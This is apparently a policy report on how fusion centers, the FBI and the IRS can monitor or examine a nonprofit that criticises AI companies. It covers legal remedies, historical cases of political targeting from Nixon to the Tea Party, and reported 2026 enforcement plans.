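Suppose two of the watchdog group's five staff, both US citizens, testify against a data center at a county hearing. Another speaker shouts that someone should blow the place up. An analyst at the state's fusion center writes a report that names all three speakers, summarises their remarks and describes the group as "anti-tech". The fusion center sends it to other fusion centers and the FBI.

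The center had good reason to report the threat and could mention that it happened at a data center hearing, but it had much less reason to name the two staff. If the report goes into a shared database covered by Part 23, their entries violate the rule, because nothing they said suggests involvement in a crime. The center might answer that Part 23 does not apply because it filed a suspicious activity report or a bulletin. That answer helps justify naming the speaker who made the threat more than naming the staff, because peaceful testimony does not indicate planning for a crime, even under the looser standard for suspicious activity reports.

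The FBI can check whether the speaker who shouted the threat was serious, and might interview the staff as witnesses. If it keeps their testimony in its own files, it must show that the record is relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. A record of who heard the threat probably meets that test, but a profile of the group's campaign against data centers probably does not, unless some evidence connects the campaign to the threat.

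None of the agencies would have to tell the group. Its best chance of finding out might be a request under a state public records law, possibly in a state far from the hearing. 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* describes how a single fusion center in New Mexico gave reporters bulletins about opponents of Flock's licence plate cameras, written by centers in Florida, Wisconsin, Colorado and elsewhere. Analysts had listed a campaign's public meetings beside acts of vandalism, although the founder of the campaign's central map project said it had never called for vandalism.

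The group could send similar requests to several states, and the two staff members could ask the FBI and DHS for records about themselves. An agency might withhold the report to protect an investigation. Members of Congress and inspectors general can see more, but they choose what to pursue and may never publish what they find. The group could also complain to a fusion center's privacy officer, who could correct the report. Complaining is free and might work faster than a lawsuit.

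If the group did obtain the report, the two staff would have the clearest claim. They could sue the FBI under the Privacy Act and ask a court to order the deletion of their testimony. Winning damages would be much harder, because they would have to prove an intentional or wilful violation that cost them money. They could not use the Act against the fusion center. Part 23 gives them no express right to sue and leaves enforcement mainly to the Justice Department, which funds many of the systems that Part 23 covers. In her December memo, Bondi told the department to prioritize grants for state and local work on domestic terrorism.

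The group itself could not use the Privacy Act, and under Laird it could not sue merely because the report made its staff nervous. It would have a stronger case if a church cancelled its next meeting after the police showed the pastor the report, or if members resigned, citing the report. It could then sue the responsible officials over a specific loss. To win a retaliation claim, it would still have to prove that its speech motivated the officials.

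An independent researcher in the country on a temporary visa would have less protection after giving the same testimony. The Privacy Act does not cover visa holders, so it would not stop DHS from keeping a record of what the researcher said. If the government later revoked the visa, the researcher could argue that the testimony was the reason, but might never see the report that would prove it.

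## How the IRS can examine a watchdog group, and what restrains it

A watchdog group will know if the IRS examines it, because the agency has to ask for its records, but it may never learn that the FBI has a file on it. Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026) points out that no official can revoke a group's 501(c)(3) status by press release, executive order or memo. The IRS must normally examine the group first, and the group can then appeal within the agency and go to court.

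### Selection and document requests

Suppose the watchdog group publishes a report on the AI company's military contracts, and three months later the IRS begins examining the group's 2025 return. The agency usually starts with the Form 990, the annual return on which a nonprofit lists its income, spending and activities. It also considers complaints from anyone, including a company the group has criticised. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny* that IRS officials are using whistleblowers to improve compliance among exempt groups.

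In the September letter from Senate Finance Committee Democrats, Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock noted that IRS procedures require impartial selection for examination and an independent review of each choice. The procedures are in the agency's manual, which it can change without a vote in Congress.

The examiner will ask for documents such as board minutes, bank statements and contracts. If the group refuses, the IRS can issue a summons, but only a court can enforce it. Under United States v. Powell (1964), the IRS must show that it has a legitimate purpose, that the documents may be relevant, that it does not already have them and that it followed the required steps. In United States v. Clarke (2014), the Supreme Court held that the recipient can question IRS officials about their motives if it points to specific facts that plausibly suggest bad faith. An official's email calling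 for action against the group because of its report could be enough, but a bare allegation of political bias would not.

The examination can end in four ways. The IRS may make no change, make no change but give written advice, negotiate an agreement with the group, or propose revocation.

### The appeal and the lawsuit

If the IRS proposes revoking a group's exemption, the group can protest within 30 days of the date on the agency's letter. The Independent Office of Appeals, which is part of the IRS but works separately from the examiners, then considers the dispute and can settle it. The group keeps its exemption during the appeal. The IRS can refuse an appeal conference if it concludes that delay would harm the government's interests, for example in a fraud case.

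If the appeal fails, the IRS issues a final determination, and the group has 90 days to sue under section 7428 of the tax code. It can choose the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court can declare that the group still qualifies for exemption. A group that ignored the 30-day deadline may lose this right too, because courts generally require it to use the IRS's appeal process first.

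The group would normally have to prove that the IRS's stated grounds were wrong. If it had broken the rules, it might lose even with proof of a political motive. In 1992 a New York church bought newspaper advertisements urging Christians not to vote for Bill Clinton, and the IRS revoked its tax exemption. The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation in Branch Ministries v. Rossotti (2000). It rejected the church's claim of selective enforcement because the church had not shown that the IRS spared others who had done the same thing.

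Revocation usually applies only to the future. The IRS can make it retroactive if the group misstated or left out important facts, or operated very differently from how it had described itself. The group could then owe income tax for past years.

Small groups most often lose their tax-exempt status without any examination, because they fail to file a Form 990 or one of its shorter versions for three years in a row. Revocation is then automatic, and PRIA's *Title 26, §7428* notes that the group cannot challenge it under that section.

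### Donors' deductions during the dispute

Donors can normally deduct gifts they make during the examination and the appeal. They risk losing the deduction for gifts made after the IRS publicly announces the revocation. If the group later wins in court, gifts made in the meantime are deductible in full. If it loses, each individual donor can still deduct up to $1,000 in total for gifts made between the announcement and the court's first ruling. A married couple counts as one donor, and anyone responsible for the conduct that led to the revocation gets no protection.

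The donor in the earlier example has an adjusted gross income of $100,000, pays a top rate of 22% and gives the group $5,000. If the group loses, only $1,000 of the gift counts. The donor can deduct only the $500 of that amount that exceeds 0.5% of income, which saves $110 in tax instead of $990. If the case lasts three years, the $1,000 limit covers all three. A cautious donor might therefore stop giving as soon as the IRS announced the revocation, even if the group was likely to win.

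### Criminal tax investigations

An examiner checks whether the group still qualifies for tax exemption, while a criminal investigator looks into whether someone deliberately committed a crime, such as lying on a return, which prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt. The group may learn of a criminal investigation late, because agents can first approach its bank, former staff and donors.

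A criminal investigation does not include a 30-day letter, an appeal to the Independent Office of Appeals or a section 7428 lawsuit. If the IRS recommends charges, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Once the IRS refers someone to the department, it can no longer use its own summonses to investigate that person, and prosecutors must rely on grand jury subpoenas and warrants. Staff can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, but the group has no such right and must hand over its records in response to a valid subpoena.

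An examination can turn into a criminal case. An examiner who finds firm signs of fraud is supposed to stop and refer the matter to the criminal division, and must not mislead the group into thinking the inquiry is still purely civil. The group should therefore hire a lawyer before its staff give interviews, even if the examination looks routine.

Marquez explains that the IRS is the only federal agency authorised to investigate tax crimes. The FBI therefore needs IRS agents to pursue tax charges against a nonprofit. By November 2026 the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations in the administration's campaign against left-wing groups, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026).

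### Campaigning, lobbying and private benefit

The ban on taking part in election campaigns is absolute. Posting "vote out the senator who killed the AI bill" would break it, even if the post cost nothing. The group could publish a yearly record of how every senator voted on AI, but a report on one senator the week before an election would be much riskier. The IRS considers the timing, the wording and whether the group treats candidates alike.

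By default, a charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities, a standard that sets no percentage. Most charities can instead elect a limit based on spending, which allows 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000 and smaller shares after that. If the watchdog group spends $600,000 a year, it can spend $115,000 on lobbying, including up to $28,750 on urging the public to contact legislators. It would owe a tax on any excess, and would lose its exemption only if it exceeded 150% of its limit over a four-year period. Advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing does not count as lobbying. For a small group that works on AI bills, electing the spending limit is usually safer.

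A charity must also serve public rather than private interests. It may not pass its earnings to insiders, for example by overpaying its founder, and it may not give outsiders more than an incidental benefit. In American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner (1989), the Tax Court denied exemption to a school that trained campaign workers because nearly all its graduates went to work for Republicans. The watchdog group could face a similar problem if a rival AI company funded it and chose which companies it criticised. A donation without that control would be much easier to defend.

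### Illegal conduct and public policy

Under the illegality doctrine, a group that has a substantial illegal purpose does not operate exclusively for charity. In 1975 the IRS applied the doctrine to an antiwar organization that urged protesters to break the law. The watchdog group would seriously risk its exemption by training people to block the entrance to a data center, but it should not lose the exemption just because one employee was arrested at a protest on a day off.

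Mintz (2026), in *Inside Job*, writes that the IRS has seldom used the doctrine but that recent federal rules have made nonprofits nervous. Mintz is general counsel of the MacArthur Foundation, a large funder, but wrote in a personal capacity. One of these rules denies student loan forgiveness for work at organisations with a "substantial illegal purpose", such as aiding illegal discrimination or repeatedly breaking state laws. The rule does not govern tax exemption, but nonprofits worry that the IRS will adopt its broad categories.

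The public-policy doctrine comes from Bob Jones University v. United States (1983). The IRS revoked the university's tax exemption because it forbade interracial dating and marriage. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation, reasoning that a charity must not act against fundamental public policy. It noted that all three branches of government had acted against racial discrimination in education for decades, and said the IRS should revoke an exemption on this ground only when there is no doubt about the policy. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but worried about the reasoning. He thought tax exemption helped limit "the influence of governmental orthodoxy" and did not want it reserved for groups that agreed with official policy.

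A president's support for rapid AI development would not meet the Bob Jones standard. Congress and the states are still arguing over how to regulate AI, so there is no settled national policy for a critic to violate. The ruling also concerned how the schools treated students, whereas the watchdog group would lose its exemption for its opinions.

The administration is now extending the doctrine in education, where it began. In September 2026, the IRS proposed rules to end tax exemptions for private schools that discriminate by race (IRS, 2026). As many as 18,000 schools with race-based diversity policies could lose their exemptions, according to Law360's *IRS Moves To Strip Schools' Tax Exemptions Over DEI Policies*. Shaw (2026) reports in *Officials, law firms, oppose proposed private school exemption rules* that House Democrats, state attorneys general and law firms want the IRS to withdraw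 or narrow the proposal.

Some Republicans fear misuse of the same doctrine. The House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9722, Fair Treatment of Religious Organizations Act* (2026) warns that a future administration could use it against traditional religious values "on purely partisan grounds". The bill would stop the IRS from considering an organisation's beliefs about marriage, sexuality or gender identity when deciding whether the organisation has a religious purpose. It would not protect secular groups with unpopular views on AI.

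### Suspension of designated terrorist organisations

Section 501(p) of the tax code suspends a group's tax exemption as soon as the government formally designates it as a terrorist organisation or a supporter of terrorism. Gifts to the group stop being tax-deductible, and the group cannot challenge the suspension in a tax case. It has to contest the designation itself, under the rules that apply to that designation. Section 501(p) had been applied to about ten organisations in two decades, according to a lawyer's review that Nonprofit Brief cites.

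A suspension under section 501(p) requires the State Department to designate the group a foreign terrorist organisation, or the Treasury to designate it under a terrorism-related sanctions order. A designation under another executive order also counts, but only if the order rests on a federal law, identifies the group as supporting or engaging in terrorism, and refers to section 501(p). Labelling a group a "domestic terrorist organization" under NSPM-7 would not by itself meet these conditions. If the watchdog group gave money to a designated foreign group, however, the Treasury could sanction the watchdog too.

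Two matching bills, S. 3445 and H.R. 6800, would expand section 501(p) by letting the Treasury Secretary designate a nonprofit as a "terrorist supporting organization". The House passed a similar bill in November 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, according to The NonProfit Times' *Threats And Bluster* (2026). The Council on Foundations' *S.3445/H.R.6800 Bill Summary* objects that a group would have only 90 days to prove it had not supported terrorists. Unlike the earlier bill, the new ones would let a group ask a court to review a decision to withhold evidence. The Treasury can already block assets under sanctions law, so the bills would mainly make it easier to act against groups it has not sanctioned, though supporters could argue that the government needs to cut off a terrorist group's funding faster than an ordinary examination allows.

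### Section 7217 and requests from senior officials

Congress passed section 7217 in 1998 to keep senior officials from choosing the IRS's targets. The text, in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, makes it a crime for certain people to ask any IRS officer or employee, "directly or indirectly", to start or stop an audit or other investigation of a particular taxpayer's tax liability. It covers:

- the President and the Vice President
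- every employee of their executive offices
- people serving in the positions listed in 5 U.S.C. 5312, which are mainly cabinet posts, except the attorney general.

The exception for the attorney general lets the Justice Department refer possible tax cases to the IRS. The list includes only the highest posts, so it also leaves out the FBI director and the deputy secretary of the Treasury. Members of Congress and private citizens can also ask for an audit. But a cabinet secretary who sent a request through a deputy would be making it "indirectly" and would still break the law.

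Three kinds of written request are legal. An official may forward a taxpayer's own request to the IRS, or ask for tax information under section 6103. The Treasury Secretary may also make a request "as a consequence of the implementation of a change in tax policy". The Treasury could abuse this third kind by announcing a new policy on nonprofits and then using it to name the groups it disliked. Wyden and Warnock asked the Treasury to produce any request it thought was of this kind and to identify the change in policy.

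A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. IRS employees must report any forbidden request to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, and face the same penalties if they wilfully fail to do so.

Section 7217 does not cover instructions about a category of groups. Under NSPM-7, the IRS commissioner must ensure that tax-exempt groups are not funding political violence and refer any that are to the Justice Department, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Directives on Political Violence and Domestic Terrorism*. Because NSPM-7 names no taxpayer, it probably does not violate Section 7217. A White House aide who then sent the IRS a list of five groups would have a much weaker defence.

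It is also unclear how the section applies to someone who holds a listed post and also runs the IRS. In January 2026 Scott Bessent was both Treasury Secretary, a post on the list, and acting head of the IRS. Read literally, the section barred him from asking an IRS employee to examine a particular group. The government could reply that the head of an agency must be able to direct its work, and that an instruction to one's own staff is not a "request" from outside. Accepting this argument would let a president avoid the law by making a cabinet secretary head of the IRS as well.

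The ban on stopping audits is already in dispute. Strohm (2026) reports in *Trump to drop $1.8B fund in IRS deal, keeps tax probe ban* that the Justice Department agreed in May 2026 to protect President Trump from investigations into his past tax filings. Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to DOJ et al* (2026) that a settlement preventing the IRS from examining the President's returns would violate section 7217. The Treasury employees' union has joined a lawsuit over the immunity, according to Accounting Today's *Justice Department sued over Trump IRS audit immunity shield* (2026).

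The watchdog group could not sue under section 7217, because only the Justice Department can prosecute violations. Prosecutors may be reluctant to charge the President's staff, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity for official acts. The section may do more good by giving an IRS employee a legal reason to refuse a request and a duty to report it.

### Confidential tax information

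Section 6103 bars the IRS from disclosing tax returns and most information it gathers about a taxpayer, including whether the taxpayer is under examination. Much of a charity's Form 990 is public under a separate rule, but the IRS's examination files and most charities' donor lists are not.

The exceptions let other officials see more:

- For a tax crime, Justice Department lawyers can see the relevant files once the IRS has referred the case.
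- For other federal crimes, prosecutors can ask a judge for a group's returns. They must show reasonable cause to believe that someone committed a specific crime, that the returns may be relevant and that they cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere.
- For terrorism, the head of a federal law enforcement agency can request information that the IRS obtained from sources other than the taxpayer. Investigators need a judge's order for the returns themselves.
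- The President can request returns in writing and must sign the request personally. The chairmen of Congress's tax committees can also request them.

The terrorism exception covers domestic terrorism, so NSPM-7 makes it more important. But the law defines domestic terrorism as criminal acts dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence the government. A report criticising AI companies does not fit that definition. An FBI agent working with IRS agents in a joint unit still needs one of these exceptions to read the watchdog group's tax files.

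### The inspector general and damages

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration investigates misconduct at the IRS and can refer crimes to the Justice Department. The group can file a complaint with the inspector general, who cannot cancel an examination or restore an exemption. The President can remove the inspector general, and an acting official held the post in September 2026. Separately, a 1998 law that Congress strengthened in 2015 generally requires the IRS to dismiss any employee who carries out an audit for a political purpose.

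If an IRS employee unlawfully looks at or discloses the group's tax information, the group can sue the United States under section 7431 within two years of finding out. It can recover $1,000 for each violation or its actual losses, whichever is greater, and punitive damages if the violation was wilful or grossly negligent. The tax code also allows damages for unlawful tax collection, but an examination is not collection, so the group could spend a year answering an examination opened in bad faith and have no claim for the lost time. It could almost never win damages from individual officers either, so its best hope of compensation would be an award of legal costs.

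### Suing before the examination ends

The Anti-Injunction Act forbids lawsuits "for the purpose of restraining the assessment or collection of any tax", so that the government can collect revenue before disputes over it are settled. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that the Act barred Bob Jones University's suit to stop the IRS from revoking its tax exemption. That ruling and another on the same day left groups with so little access to the courts that Congress created the section 7428 lawsuit in 1976, according to *Contesting Adverse IRS Determinations Through Declaratory Judgment Actions*.

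Z Street v. Koskinen (2015) allowed a narrow kind of suit against the IRS despite the Anti-Injunction Act. Z Street, a pro-Israel group, had applied for tax exemption and said an IRS agent told it that the agency was giving extra scrutiny to groups whose views on Israel differed from the administration's. It sued for a fair process, not for the exemption itself. The D.C. Circuit let the case continue because Z Street was trying to end unconstitutional delay rather than avoid a tax. An applicant can sue under section 7428 if the IRS has not decided within 270 days, but that would not have protected Z Street from discrimination during the wait.

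True the Vote v. IRS (2016) concerned conservative groups whose applications the IRS had delayed, a controversy that became public in 2013. The IRS argued that the cases were over because it had since approved most of the applications. The D.C. Circuit let the groups continue to seek court orders because the agency had not shown that the discrimination had ended permanently, but it rejected their claims for damages.

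Both rulings involved applicants, so they do not settle what an existing charity can do during an examination. The watchdog group could ask a court to make the IRS use neutral criteria when choosing which groups to examine. The government would reply that an examination is the first step towards assessing tax and that the group can sue under section 7428 if it loses its status. That reply would be strong against a request to cancel the examination. It would be weaker if the group had documents showing that officials selected it for its opinions, because a section 7428 case cannot undo months of investigation used as punishment.

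The group should also keep its claim specific. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ordered a lower court to dismiss a general challenge to an IRS test for political activity, according to National Taxpayers Union's *Expanding IRS Data Collection Powers Would Harm Donor Privacy*. The court said the challengers could attack only the test's wording, not how the IRS might apply it.

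### The PROOF Act

On 3 September 2026, two House Democrats, Lloyd Doggett and Terri Sewell, introduced the Protecting the Rights Of Organizations Fairly (PROOF) Act. *Doggett and Sewell Introduce PROOF Act* (2026), from Doggett's office, argues that many of the protections for nonprofits exist only in the IRS's internal manual, which does not have the force of law. IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano had told Doggett in March that he was "100%" committed to avoiding political targeting, but his commitment does not bind his successors.

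As summarised in PRIA's *PROOF Act* (2026), the bill would require the IRS to:

- send written notice before an examination, naming the examiner, the tax years and the issues
- explain why it needs each document and allow at least 30 days for a reply
- keep a formal record of the case and give the group access to it
- hold a closing conference and wait at least 30 days between proposing revocation and making it final.

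The bill would bar the IRS from revoking an exemption unless the record supported the decision, and from holding a group's failure to answer an improper request against it. Churches, which already have special protection from examinations, would get separate rules. The bill would apply to examinations begun after 31 December 2024, so it could help groups already under examination.

For the watchdog group, the rules on documents may matter most, because they would make it harder for an examiner to demand every email its five staff had sent. The IRS could object that a dishonest charity would delay the examination by disputing each request. Congress could address this with a short deadline for resolving disputes. But none of the bill's guarantees directly bans the IRS from selecting a group for its opinions. An official could choose the group because of its report on the AI company and then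 follow every required step.

The bill had not moved beyond the House Ways and Means Committee by its last recorded action, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10258* (2026). A more modest proposal has support from both parties. In July the Senate Finance Committee voted 26 to 1 to approve the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, including an amendment on exempt-status appeals from Warnock and the Republican James Lankford. Congress already required the IRS to offer such appeals in 2015, so Independent Sector's *Bipartisan Amendment to Protect IRS Due Process for Nonprofits* (2026) overstates the change when it describes the amendment as writing the right to appeal into law. The new duty to tell groups about the right, and the plan to let the appeals office hire its own lawyers, would still help. The Senate bill was awaiting a full Senate vote, according to ECFA's *Bipartisan Effort Would Protect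 Tax-Exempt Status Appeals*.

### The case for firmer enforcement

Tax exemption is a conditional public benefit that other taxpayers partly fund. In Regan v. Taxation With Representation (1983), the Supreme Court compared it to a cash grant and held that Congress need not subsidise a charity's lobbying. If the IRS rarely checks whether groups meet the conditions, dishonest ones can keep money intended for charity.

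In January 2026, every Republican on the Ways and Means Committee urged tougher oversight of nonprofits. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Letter to The Honorable Scott Bessent and The Honorable Frank Bisignano* (2026) called for a "more hands-on approach". Its main example was Feeding Our Future, a Minnesota nonprofit that was supposed to feed poor children; the scheme around it took more than $250 million. The committee had by then referred 11 nonprofits to the IRS, according to the Office of Rep. Randy Feenstra's *Feenstra Joins Ways and Means Republicans in Urging IRS to Crack Down* (2026).

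The example of Feeding Our Future supports better administration more than wider grounds for revocation. The group lost its exemption automatically in February 2020, after three years without the required filings. It kept advertising itself as exempt, and in June a state agency approved it for a federal food programme, possibly because the IRS had been slow to update its records. Faster updates and closer contact with the states would address that failure without requiring the IRS to judge a group's politics.

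The committee's other complaint, that some groups promote "anti-American and/or pro-terrorist ideals", raises more difficulty. Sending money to a terrorist group is a crime and a good reason to revoke an exemption, but holding an ideal is not a crime or a good reason to revoke one. In the Regan case, the Court also warned that the result would be different if Congress used subsidies to suppress dangerous ideas. In Big Mama Rag v. United States (1980), the IRS had denied an exemption to a feminist newspaper under its test for educational groups. The D.C. Circuit struck down the test because it was so vague that officials could apply it according to their own views.

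Some Democrats also want tighter rules for exempt groups but distrust the people who would apply them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Scrutiny of Tax-Exempt Status Leaves Democrats Skittish*, said there was no evidence that the administration would act in an "even-handed non-political way". The IRS could partly address that concern by publishing its selection criteria, choosing some groups at random, and requiring career staff to approve any examination that began with a politician's complaint. An AI watchdog group that overpaid its founder could still lose its exemption, but it would then have less reason to suspect that its reports had prompted the examination.

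## The record of political tax enforcement against nonprofits

A group that the IRS examines soon after it publishes a critical report can rarely tell whether the report was the reason. Outsiders learned the details of the two best-known cases of political selection, in the Nixon years and from 2010, only because investigators with legal powers read the agency's internal files. In both cases, the IRS burdened groups mainly by watching, delaying and questioning them, and seldom revoked a tax exemption.

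### The Nixon administration's files on activists

In 1969, under pressure from the White House and a Senate subcommittee, the IRS secretly set up a unit to collect information on activist groups. By 1973 the unit, later called the Special Service Staff, had files on 2,873 organisations and 8,585 people, according to the Church Committee. The FBI supplied much of the material, including a list of about 2,300 organisations sorted into the old left, the new left and the right wing. Staff usually opened a file because of someone's politics and only then looked for a tax problem.

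Donald Alexander abolished the unit in August 1973, about three months after he became IRS commissioner. He said that political or social views, "'extremist' or otherwise, are irrelevant to taxation". In 1975 and 1976, congressional investigators published most of what is now known about the unit, so many of its subjects learned of their files years after the IRS opened them, if at all.

Nixon's aides also wanted the IRS to pursue particular opponents. In September 1972 White House counsel John Dean gave the previous commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of staff and supporters of George McGovern, the Democratic presidential candidate. Walters took it to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list away. Congressional staff later found no evidence that the IRS had treated the people on the list more harshly than others. The House Judiciary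 Committee nevertheless included the attempts to misuse the IRS in the second article of impeachment it approved in 1974.

The closest parallel to an AI watchdog from those years is the Center on Corporate Responsibility, which pressed large companies to change their conduct. The IRS long delayed its application for tax exemption, then refused it. The group sued, and the IRS's papers included a note about possible White House pressure. The judge ruled for the group in December 1973 when the White House would not produce the documents he wanted. The note and the White House's refusal gave the group evidence of motive that most groups never obtain.

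Congress rewrote section 6103 in 1976 to make tax returns confidential by default. It made requests like Dean's a specific crime only in 1998, when it passed section 7217.

### The Tea Party applications

Starting in 2010, IRS staff in Cincinnati set aside applications for tax exemption from groups whose names included terms such as "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12". Most applicants wanted 501(c)(4) status, which exempts a group from income tax and allows some campaigning but does not let donors deduct their gifts. The staff had a legitimate reason to check how much campaigning an applicant planned, but a group's name is poor evidence of that.

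In May 2013 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported that the IRS had used inappropriate criteria for more than 18 months. His auditors reviewed 296 applications that the agency had set aside as potentially political, and found that:

- by December 2012 the IRS had approved 108 and refused none, while applicants had withdrawn 28
- the other 160 had been open for between 206 and 1,138 days
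- 91 of the 296 files contained no sign of significant campaigning
- of the 170 groups that received requests for more information, 98 had faced unnecessary questions, and the IRS had asked some for their donors' names.

IRS managers told the auditors that nobody outside the agency had influenced the criteria. The inspector general focused on the conservative names, although most of the applications his auditors counted did not contain them. Democrats complained that this focus made the problem look one-sided.

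In a second report in 2017, his office examined 17 other criteria that the IRS had used between 2004 and 2013. They included "Progressive", "Occupy", "Green Energy" and names connected with ACORN, a left-leaning community organising group. The report showed that the IRS had not looked only for conservative terms, but it did not prove that the agency had treated both sides equally, which would depend on how many groups of each kind it had delayed and for how long.

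The Senate Finance Committee was also divided after a two-year bipartisan inquiry. In 2015 its members agreed that IRS managers had handled the applications badly, but Republicans also saw political bias, while Democrats found no evidence of it. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation that October without charges, citing "mismanagement, poor judgment and institutional inertia".

In October 2017 the IRS apologised to 41 of the groups in a court settlement and admitted that it had treated them wrongly. In a separate case, the government agreed to pay $3.5 million to a class of 428 groups, or about $8,200 each before legal fees. By then, some had waited seven years for a remedy, and the elections they had hoped to influence were over.

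The IRS could repeat this mistake with AI groups without any instruction from the White House. If busy staff set aside every application containing the words "AI safety", they would delay a university reading group along with an organisation that planned to campaign against a senator.

### The joint initiative of the FBI and the IRS

Evidence about the current administration is less complete, because much of it comes from unnamed sources and no investigator has published the internal files. In *Trump team preparing to install ‘allies’ at the IRS*, Lubin describes an October 2025 press report that officials planned to put allies in the IRS's criminal division and weaken the role of IRS lawyers in criminal investigations. A senior IRS official was reportedly drawing up a list of potential targets that included the billionaire donor George Soros. House Democrats asked the inspector general to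 investigate. The list has not become public.

The next report was better sourced. In March 2026, CBS News' *FBI and IRS to investigate nonprofit groups for domestic terrorism links* described a new joint initiative. An IRS Criminal Investigation spokesperson confirmed on the record that the division was working with the FBI to investigate people and organisations "that may be funding domestic terrorism or political violence". Unnamed sources said the initiative would have a "mission control command center" at the FBI, with IRS agents on one-year assignments.

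The Justice Department said it was committed to protecting everyone's freedom to speak and to prosecuting conduct that meets Congress's definition of domestic terrorism. Tom Brzozowski, the department's former domestic terrorism counsel, doubted that the FBI had an adequate legal basis for a list of groups to investigate. The two positions are compatible in principle, since both would allow an investigation of someone who pays for firebombs. They conflict if agents start with a group's opinions and then search its accounts for a crime.

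IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano told senators on 15 April that 15 IRS employees were working at the Justice Department on domestic terrorism, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Moves Workers to DOJ for Domestic Terrorism Task Force* (2026). A group that size could cause serious difficulties for a handful of organisations, though it could not examine the whole nonprofit sector.

In The NonProfit Times, Tenenbaum, a lawyer, described "a lot of saber-rattling" at that stage but "no meaningful, if any" IRS crackdown affecting most exempt groups. He was talking about tax exemption, so his assessment does not conflict with later news of criminal investigations, which the IRS conducts in secret.

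Prosecutors also acted outside the tax system. A grand jury indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that tracks extremists, for allegedly funnelling millions in donations to extremist groups. Bloomberg Government reports that critics call the charge politically motivated. The department also published a 200-page report alleging that the Biden administration had targeted religious nonprofits. If true, those allegations strengthen the case for neutral rules, but they do not justify targeting left-wing groups in return.

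### Changes to the nonprofit return

On 23 April the Treasury announced that it would revise Form 990 to show more about government grants, contracts and fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity receives and manages money for a project that has no tax exemption of its own. Many legitimate projects begin this way to save the cost of setting up a charity, and a new AI watchdog might do the same.

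The administration argues that the arrangement can hide who runs a project and where its money goes. "Public money and tax-exempt status demand public accountability," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, as quoted in eJewishPhilanthropy's *What do looming changes to 990 Forms mean for nonprofits*. Ken Kies, the acting IRS chief counsel, said in a statement to Fox News that tax exemption "is not immunity from scrutiny" and that a group should be ready to show who controls its money.

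The redesign of the form is the best-documented part of the administration's programme and the easiest to defend. The form would apply to groups of every political view, and the law firm Covington (2026) says the Treasury expects to publish proposed rules and take public comments before finalising the changes. The last major redesign was in 2008.

Critics told eJewishPhilanthropy that funders could still hide their donations while every nonprofit faced more paperwork. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy* (2026), left-leaning groups worry that the disclosures will help the administration target organisations that do not share its priorities. A fiscal sponsor that publicly lists a project attacking a government AI contract could draw attention to all its other projects. But the same disclosure could expose a sponsor that took a large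 fee and did nothing, so the fear is a better reason to restrict how officials select targets than to keep the arrangements hidden.

In August, unnamed sources told CBS News that the administration was also considering a question on Form 990 about whether a group's leaders had convictions for certain financial or terrorism-related crimes (*IRS proposal would force nonprofits to disclose fraud or terrorism convictions*). Officials saw the question partly as a way to press groups to cut ties with such people. An AI group whose officers have no such convictions would have little to fear from it.

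### The Treasury "blueprint"

On 27 August 2026, the New York Post reported that members of Bessent's "inner circle" were developing a "blueprint" for revoking the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups. In their letter of 2 September, Senators Wyden and Warnock of the Senate Finance Committee quote the newspaper as saying officials wanted to finish "a good chunk of the crackdown" before the November elections. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the plan also included civil penalties and "massive back payments".

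*Trump Weaponizes IRS Against Liberal Nonprofits* (Kuttner, 2026) lists the reported targets, which include Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center, a group that monitors private equity firms, a large labour union, and two organisations that criticise technology companies, MediaJustice and the Athena Coalition.

The report rests on unnamed officials, and the blueprint has not been published. The report is detailed and fits the previous October's report of a target list, which makes it more credible, though both could describe ideas that officials discussed and never carried out. Doggett and Sewell (2026), in a letter to Bisignano, quote one official complaining of "a lot of internal pressure to get it done" while some people at the IRS were "moving too slowly". If that account is accurate, IRS procedures or staff were still slowing the plan in August, much as Walters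 and Shultz had stopped Dean's list in 1972.

Legal objections also come from outside the Democratic Party. Walter Olson, writing for the Cato Institute, called the plan "dangerous and constitutionally suspect" and said the IRS must not apply an ideological test for exemption. Lawson Bader, who runs the conservative fund DonorsTrust, had already defended liberal foundations' right not to be investigated without evidence of illegality. Supporters of the plan could answer that some of the named groups may have broken the law. The proper way to find out is for career staff to select groups for examination based on evidence, without regard to an election deadline.

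On 14 April, Doggett and Sewell led a group of House Democrats in sending Bisignano a letter with sixteen questions. They asked whether the President or Bessent had requested an audit of any particular taxpayer, who had compiled the reported list, and whether anyone had shared confidential tax information outside the IRS. The agency acknowledged the letter eight days later but had not answered any of the questions by 1 September.

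The two senators made ten requests, the first for the blueprint, and set a deadline of 15 September. They also asked whether any official had pressed the IRS to speed up action against particular groups before the elections, and whether Bessent had stepped aside from matters involving Soros, whose investment firm once employed him. They told the Treasury to preserve its emails and encrypted messages. No public answer is known. The government's main reply to the general accusation remains Bisignano's earlier testimony that the President's statements about opponents had "no influence" on the IRS.

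### The four criminal investigations

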